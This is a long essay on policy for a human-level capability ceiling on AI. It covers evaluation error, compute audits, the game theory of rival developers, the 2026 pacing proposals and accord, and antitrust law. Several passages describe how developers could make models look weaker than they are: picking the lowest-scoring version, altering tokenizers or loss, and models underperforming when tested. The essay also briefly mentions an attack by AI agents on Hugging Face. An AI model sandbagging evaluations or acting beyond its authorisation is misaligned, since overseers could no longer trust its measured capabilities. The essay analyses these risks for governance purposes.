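A model's measured score can be at most 144 if the developer has to prove compliance, but up to 156 if the regulator has to prove a breach. That 12-point difference equals almost ten months of progress, so developers would have good reason to accept a strict-sounding ceiling and then lobby over the burden of proof.

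For the ceiling to work, the developer should have to stay at 144. This 6-point safety margin puts it about five months further behind uncapped rivals than the ceiling alone would. At one doubling in task length for every 5 index points, the margin also cuts the length of task an instance can handle by a factor of about 2.3. If human level meant tasks that take a professional eight hours, the capped instance would manage only about three and a half. Allowing another 5 points for undiscovered elicitation methods would raise the total margin to 11 points, or nearly nine months, and cut the task length to under two hours. Customers who had expected the equivalent of a skilled professional would get something closer to a junior one.

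Rivals' lead grows every year because of the ceiling, but the margin accounts for the same number of points of that lead each year unless testing gets worse.

Averaging four independent tests would halve the random part of the error, from 6 points to 3. Good tests are expensive, though, because they require measuring how people perform. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, or nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. More tests also wouldn't reduce errors that all the tests share, such as when testers overlook the same useful tool every time.

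Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, partly because models outgrow the tasks. Evaluators checking a human-level ceiling would have less of this problem than those tracking the frontier, because they need good tasks only around that level and don't have to invent longer ones every few months. They would still need to replace tasks that leaked into training data.

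### When developers want a low score

The margin above covers honest error, but a ceiling would also reward developers for making their models look weak, and they might not need to lie to do it. If 6 points is a 95% range and a developer tests ten equally capable versions of a model, the lowest score will on average be almost 5 points too low. Submitting that version would cancel most of the safety margin. The inspector can prevent this by choosing which version to test or by requiring the developer to disclose every result.

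*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines how companies could manipulate a limit on pretraining loss. Its simplest example is a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss on that text is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

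An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to spot. A company could change its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. It could train the model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, so that its score at predicting the next token no longer reflects its ability. It could also include data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo. Kaplan makes a similar objection, and oaoage adds in a summary of Kaplan's post that even the evaluation's format can change the score.

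Some of these changes also have ordinary engineering purposes, so it may be unclear whether a company is cheating. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit must rely on either the companies' good faith or technically competent auditors. The auditors would read the training code and data, and might train the model further to recover abilities the company had deliberately hidden. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because they expect people to notice the worst manipulation and improve the standard over time.

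Tests that compare a finished model with professionals should be harder to manipulate than a loss figure, because they measure work that customers pay for. But AI companies have so far competed for high scores, and the usual precautions, such as keeping test questions secret, guard against scores that are too high. Under a ceiling, inspectors would need to guard against scores that are too low. They could, for example, compare the test results with what the company tells its customers, since it can't easily advertise that its instances outperform professional programmers while telling the inspector that they don't.

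Models may also underperform when tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's assurances were part of the reason for trusting the GPT-5 results.

### Testing from outside the company

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Public testing is cheap, many groups can repeat it, and the developer can't control what they publish. Over months, thousands of users will probably try more setups than any official inspector would. But they can find a breach only after the model has been released, and they never see models that the company keeps for its own use. Those may matter most, since a developer's best instances help build their successors.

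Testing before release solves the first problem, but testers usually have little time and depend heavily on the company. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. METR ran a few of its own tests, including one on open-ended research and one on training a small language model quickly. Its assessment relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Ten business days is about enough for one time-horizon evaluation, but checking a ceiling would require searching through many configurations.

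An outsider can also review the company's own argument. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence. It criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Reviewers can catch a bad argument, but they may never find out if the developer leaves out its strongest model or its best elicitation method.

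### Embedded evaluators: METR at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can see much more than outside testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see much of this information and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave METR's team equipment and workspace.

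In its first assessment under this arrangement, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment didn't cover whether any model exceeded human level, but it is the best available test of how this kind of access works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

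METR's evaluators saw information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A ceiling would produce the same kind of dispute whenever a model came close to it.

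Even with good access, METR got a wide range of estimates. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

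The public could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its findings.

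Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold its research methods, since publishing them could speed up its competitors and make the race worse. But Anthropic most wants to hide the evidence from its competitors, who have the most reason to doubt a favourable verdict.

Redactions might do less damage under a ceiling. To show that a model falls short of skilled programmers, evaluators mainly need to publish its scores, the human scores and the test conditions, which would give competitors little help in training a better model. Showing that they tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities would be more difficult, because convincing evidence would include the training methods they used and how the model responded, and a competitor could learn from both. As a compromise, a second group of evaluators could repeat the work in private, so that rivals don't have to rely on one team's judgement.

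For this assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa writes that it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Those methods were reasonable for studying the speed of research, but inspectors enforcing a ceiling would have to run the models, choose their own configurations and train the models further.

Independence is also hard to maintain. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and METR took no payment from Anthropic. But METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An earlier METR inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face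 used about $400,000 worth of tokens. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits. Thorough testing uses a lot of computing, so inspectors enforcing a ceiling would need another source of money or a developer obliged to pay regardless of their findings.

### Auditing computing power

Another way to check a developer is to track how it uses its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The purpose is to pace AI rather than cap instances. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work.

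1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer's terms rule that out.
2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit and separates work that could make models more capable from work that couldn't, using both AI and human reviewers. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
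3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research, so that readers can judge whether it is relabelling them.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure and reports any discrepancy it couldn't resolve.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. They base that figure on an analysis of possible attacks, not a trial with a real company. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reports. The attacks that worry them most include doing research on another company's machines and misclassifying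 capabilities research as something else.

With these accounts, a company or government could cap the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare stronger rules. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

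The estimate depends on how closely AI progress follows the computing power used for research. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth in computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can handle. But that model rules out an explosion in AI progress driven by better software alone, which is one of the main things a cap would have to slow.

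A 15% cap would drastically change present practice. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic could use the freed chips to serve more customers, which would recover some of the cost. In Dean and Larsen's example, cutting capabilities research from 64% of computing to 19% lets the share for customers rise from 19% to 51%.

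Anthropic already accepts part of the idea. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists computing allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, and says embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. But Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

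Even a perfect audit of this kind can't show how capable an instance is, because it measures research effort. If a company uses only 15% of its computing for capabilities research, its models still improve and will eventually pass any fixed ceiling. Another company might use 64% to make human-level instances cheaper and never breach one. When Westover and Sheffield define capabilities research for pacing, they treat activities that use little computing as negligible. That makes sense for slowing overall progress, but a better prompt or a short round of further training might lift an instance over the ceiling while using almost no computing.

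The logs could still help inspectors find out which instances a company is running. Suppose a developer sells capped instances but secretly uses stronger ones for its own research. Testing its products would not reveal this, but a log of internal jobs would show which model ran each one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a similar rule, a "freeze" that bars a company from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. They consider compute caps about as good as such freezes or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

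Any of these rules would require auditors to check for computing that the company hasn't disclosed, because an instance on hidden machines would escape both the log and the capability tests. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools for verifying what data centres run aren't ready to deploy. Until they are, auditors will depend heavily on the company's records and on employees willing to report what those records leave out.

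## Getting rival developers to agree on a ceiling

A developer that would not adopt the ceiling alone might accept it if its rivals did too, since its customers could not then switch to a supplier with stronger AI. But each company that signed would know that any of them could gain by cheating.

### A model with two developers

Suppose two equally good developers have promised to cap their instances, and each now decides whether to keep the promise. The table gives each possible result an invented score, which reflects everything a developer cares about, including its profits and the risk of a catastrophe.

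| | Rival keeps the ceiling | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the ceiling | 3 each | developer 0, rival 4 |
| Developer breaks it | developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

If the rival keeps the ceiling, the developer gets 3 points by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If the rival breaks it, the developer gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking the ceiling is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both developers break it and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described the AI companies' position as one.

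A more solemn promise wouldn't change these scores, but a penalty would. Let d be the probability that inspectors detect a breach, and F the penalty, measured in the same points. Cheating gains one point and costs d × F on average, so it stops paying when

d × F > 1.

If the penalty F is 4, which cancels a lone cheater's entire payoff, inspectors need to detect more than 25% of breaches to make cheating worse than complying on average. If F is 2, they need to detect more than half. If F is 1 or less, even detecting every breach isn't enough.

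For a product on sale, d might be close to 100%, but it is probably much lower for a model that a company keeps for its own research. If inspectors would find such a model one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, or two and a half times what the cheater would get.

### When trust is enough

The game changes if the lone cheater's score drops from 4 to 2, perhaps because its leaders fear losing control of a stronger model. A developer that expects its rival to keep the ceiling now gets 3 by keeping it too and only 2 by breaking it, so it keeps the ceiling even if there is no penalty for cheating. But if it expects the rival to cheat, it still does better by cheating. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

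Let q be the probability that the rival keeps the ceiling. For the developer, keeping the ceiling is worth 3q on average and breaking it is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so keeping it is better when q is above 50%. Even a weak penalty for cheating lowers this threshold. If the penalty averages half a point, the threshold falls to 25%.

Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a single cheater can spoil the agreement, a developer with four rivals needs all four to comply. Assuming the rivals decide independently, each must be at least 84% likely to comply for it to be more likely than not that all four do.

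The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than people assume. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if you build it, 60% if your competitor builds it first, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If you expect your competitor to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. If you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

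By his numbers, rushing alone is surprisingly hard to justify. We can score extinction as 0, survival in a world led by your side as 1, and survival in a world led by the competitor as v. If the slow path leads to a world halfway between those two, holding back together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, compared with 0.5 for rushing alone. Holding back is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so you would prefer rushing only if you valued the competitor's future less than about a ninth as much as your own.

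An agreement on a ceiling only works if the people deciding believe the risk is large enough to justify holding back when their rivals do. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the danger isn't real may rush whatever the others do, and wouldn't want an agreement. Companies also have a commercial reason to break the ceiling, since the one that does so collects the revenue while everyone shares the danger. A company whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would probably want to break the ceiling whatever its rivals did, while one whose leaders put it at 50% might keep to it if the others did. Companies negotiating a ceiling could therefore disagree about whether they would gain by breaking it.

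### What makes rivals more willing to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each matches a number in the model. A company is more willing to cooperate if it trusts the others to cooperate (a high q), if everyone gains a lot from cooperating (the 3), if it loses little by cooperating alone (the 0), if it gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival (the 4), and if everyone does badly when nobody cooperates (the 1).

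The loss from cooperating alone is probably the factor developers could do most to reduce. An agreement could let them drop the ceiling as soon as inspectors confirm that a rival has breached it. Business customers seldom switch suppliers quickly, so a developer that learned of the breach within three months might lose little. If this raised its score for cooperating alone in the stag hunt from 0 to 0.5, the confidence it needs that its rival will cooperate would fall from 50% to 33%. However, an easy exit also means that one false alarm could end the ceiling for everybody.

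*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models what happens without any agreement, when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster is the winner's s. The teams also have some enmity, e, towards each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

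Take two teams that know each other's skill, and suppose the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The trailing team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then has about an s − Δ chance of a result it values at 1.
2. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth (1 − e)s to it.
3. It therefore cuts safety whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means whenever s is greater than Δ/e.

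So the leader chooses a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, it chooses 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles its safety level to 0.4. A larger lead also raises the safety level, which is the argument for using up a lead to be careful.

Adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals can increase it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to give up. This complicates a ceiling, which depends on inspectors learning a great deal about every developer. The model of competing teams doesn't include an agreement, so the result isn't evidence against inspection itself. But it is a reason for inspectors to publish whether each AI model complies, and to be more careful about publishing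 which company could most quickly build something stronger.

### Why the temptation grows

A ceiling that holds at first may fail after a few years. Developers would keep finding better ways to train models, if only to make capped instances cheaper, and many of those methods would also make stronger instances. Researchers call this unused progress an overhang.

Larsen and colleagues write that a company breaking a limit on pretraining loss could catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the level it would have reached with no limit. Somebody could also leak or steal the methods left unused under the limit, which would help developers outside the agreement. Nearly every way of slowing AI has a similar problem. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a rule that delays deployment leaves finished models that a company can release.

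Suppose each year of unused progress adds one point to a lone cheater's payoff in the first table, while the penalty stays at 4.

| Years under the ceiling | Gain from cheating | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 25% |
| 1 | 2 points | 50% |
| 2 | 3 points | 75% |
| 3 | 4 points | 100%, which is impossible |

After three years, no inspector is good enough to deter cheating, so the penalty has to grow too. The stag hunt breaks down sooner, because the lone cheater's score rises from 2 to 3 after one year. From then on, even a developer that fully trusts its rival has nothing to lose by cheating. The rate of one point a year is a guess, and the gain might level off if customers stopped caring about extra ability.

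A limit on the pace of progress can release its overhang slowly by letting models improve a little at a time, but a human-level ceiling can't, because letting models improve past human level would end the ceiling. Larsen and colleagues suggest restricting research into better pretraining methods as well. Under a ceiling, that restriction would reduce the overhang but also remove some of the improvements that were supposed to make capped instances competitive.

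They still think a limit with an overhang can be worth having. It does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time does good. Suppose a dangerous model is one year away. Developers hold the ceiling for two years, then one of them breaks it and makes that year's progress in six months. The model arrives after two and a half years, 18 months later than it would have without the ceiling, but people have half as long to react to each step on the way. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how people used the first two years. Carlsmith also worries about this sudden burst of progress, because society would not have adapted to any of what had built up. The burst may never happen if the ceiling lasts.

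### What rival leaders agreed to in September 2026

Before September 2026, calls for restraint had achieved little. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

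Anthropic moved closer to a conditional offer in June 2026, when it said in an essay quoted by Felstead that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt behaves this way when it is willing to cooperate but not yet sure of the others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt because each hunter has to know that the others are willing, and that they know this about each other.

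Amodei published his proposal for pacing on 12 September. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
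3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that three rivals answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said in a magazine interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to those who agreed and counts Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, as a dissenter.

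It was a remarkable day for companies that had been feuding for years, but none of their replies named a rate, a level, a date or a penalty, and nobody mentioned holding instances at human ability. Berkowitz said it was not yet clear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant. The exchange raised q but did not change F. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's proposal for common limits went further by suggesting what to measure, though it did not set the numbers.

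Embedded evaluators would usefully raise d, the chance of detection. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that an industry can restrain itself against its own interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. In the model he is right about penalties, because a high chance of detection multiplied by a penalty of zero is still zero. In practice, a company whose evaluators reported a breach would be somewhat embarrassed and might lose recruits. That could be enough to hold it to a small concession, but seems far too little to hold it to a ceiling that requires it to give up more every year.

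Amodei himself sets a limit on the second step. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* applies the same logic to a single leading team rather than a group of companies. A human-level ceiling is meant to last indefinitely, but an agreement among American companies alone would soon use up their lead if the four-month lag of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, is a fair guide to its size. A longer agreement would have to include China.

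David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, drew the opposite conclusion from the same day's events. In a late-night post he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they had only wanted rules that favoured them. The dare has some force against companies that say they are willing to do so, but it asks them to play the first game as though it were the second.

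### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control.

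- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
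- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

None of the terms limits how capable a model may become or how fast it may improve, so a developer could carry out all four layers perfectly and still release the strongest model it can build. The accord also contained little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already put several of the practices in place. This probably explains why Huang, who had dissented from the slowdown earlier in the month, signed alongside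 Amodei. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord could still help anyone who later wanted a ceiling. A ceiling would need the accord's outside auditors to test for breaches, and the companies that would have to agree to it already meet regularly under the accord. But the accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it, so it could not enforce a ceiling by itself.

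### The antitrust problem

American competition law could punish developers just for agreeing to a ceiling. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause risks falling into this group because it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

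A ceiling on each instance would allow more competition than a pause would. Developers could still sell as many instances as they liked, undercut each other's prices and compete to organise the best collectives, so their lawyers would presumably describe the ceiling as a product safety standard. A court might reject that argument, because the companies would be agreeing to keep their best products off the market, including some that customers already use.

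The safety argument may not help under the rule of reason either. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have bought nothing. But a company would find out only after years of litigation, at the risk of triple damages.

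The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the limit. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a type of model when one such model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | Legal risk, in Felstead's view | In the two-developer model |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | little, because there is no agreement | relies on trust alone |
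| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor | easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | raises detection |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | high, possibly illegal per se | can add detection and penalties |

Binding commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make the agreement work, but they would also prove to a court that it exists. So almost anything companies do among themselves to raise d or F makes them easier to sue. A fixed ceiling might fit the shared-auditor arrangement better than a pause, because each company would have its own models tested against the same limit and one company's failure needn't stop the others. But few companies would sign without a clause saying that their ceiling applies only while their rivals keep theirs, and that clause would remove the advantage.

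On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to a slowdown, largely on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

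An essay and three approving posts may not amount to an agreement. But the complaint also cites the July employees' statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier, which should worry anyone who hopes trust will be enough. In a stag hunt, companies build trust by publicly telling each other they are willing to cooperate, and under the complaint's legal theory each such message is evidence for the plaintiffs.

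### What government support would change

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law to begin. They may both be right. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives AI companies several ways to work together on safety. But agreeing to withhold products is very different from sharing test methods, and a waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't obviously protect an agreement on a ceiling.

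Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The companies still asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

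The suspicion that leading companies support rules to protect their lead is reasonable for many AI rules, but it fits a human-level ceiling less well. A ceiling stops the leaders and lets everyone else catch up, so it does little to protect their lead. The testing could still keep newcomers out, since a small company would find it much harder to pay for weeks of evaluation against skilled professionals. If the government wanted to allow a ceiling without protecting the incumbents, it could fund the tests itself.

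Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice says how it views a plan before the companies carry it out. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another thought that letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and would invite other exceptions.

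A favourable letter would make it safer for companies to talk and perhaps to share an auditor. But customers could still sue, and Felstead points out that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. The letter also wouldn't add a penalty for cheating. A true exemption would do more, because companies could then sign a contract with heavy damages for any breach and ask a court to enforce it. The contract would bind only the companies that signed it, though, and a developer would gain most from staying out once everyone else had joined.

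Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If the law required developers to stop at a stated capability, he argues, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because rivals would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. The law could also set the penalty and cover companies that would never have signed an agreement.

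## Enforcing a ceiling by law and across borders

A national law would bind every developer in the country, and lawmakers could set penalties larger than anything a developer gains by cheating. But a government can control a model's ability only indirectly, through the chips, the computing used to train and run the model, its release, and the developer's internal use of it.

Chips are the easiest of these to track. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A regulator can count training compute before a model exists, since a developer has to plan a big training run and gather the hardware for it. The compute used to run a model determines how many instances a developer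 can operate and how fast. A government can also forbid a release, but only before the developer publishes the weights, and internal use is the hardest to detect.

None of these measures how able an instance is. A regulator has to either test ability directly, which gives uncertain results, or use computing power as a proxy.

### Limits on training and running speed

The physicist Aguirre proposes the closest thing to a legal cap on a single system. Governments would ban using more than 10^27 operations to train a model, or more than 10^20 operations per second to run one. He hopes that hard limits would hold AI's general capability to "approximately human level".

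Aguirre also expects people to combine many components into larger systems, with no single component close to AGI, much like a collective of capped instances. He concedes that such systems may take more engineering effort than one enormous network, but he thinks limits on computing help here by making the safer design more practical. This directly answers the competitive objection, because a developer loses no customers by forgoing the enormous network if no rival is allowed to build it.

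The training limit covers all the computing that contributed to a model. If a developer spends 10^24 operations on a base model and 10^23 on further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^24. If it trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large one's training counts too, so a small model that took 10^23 operations would count as slightly over 10^26 if the large one took 10^26. Without this rule, a developer could train a large model, copy its skills into a small one and register only the small one.

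The running limit is less suitable for a per-instance ceiling, because it applies to a whole system of connected networks. By Aguirre's conversions, 10^20 operations a second is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Suppose an instance uses 100 billion parameters for each token it writes, at two operations per parameter, and writes 100 tokens a second. It needs

2 × 10^11 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 operations a second,

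so the limit leaves room for five million such instances working together. A regulator who tightened it would shrink the collective long before slowing down any one member. To limit how fast each instance thinks, the law would need a separate and far lower figure for each instance.

Aguirre wants AI chips to help enforce the limits. The chips can hold secret cryptographic keys, which would let a regulator monitor and control them remotely. The regulator could check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal, since nothing travels faster than light. It could also let each chip connect only to approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster, and license a fixed amount of computing at a time, so that a model stops running when the licence runs out. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version.

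His plan starts with the American government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 operations, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote regulator. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then set up an international agency, like the one for atomic energy, with the power to lower the limits as algorithms improve.

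### Why a fixed compute limit does not fix capability

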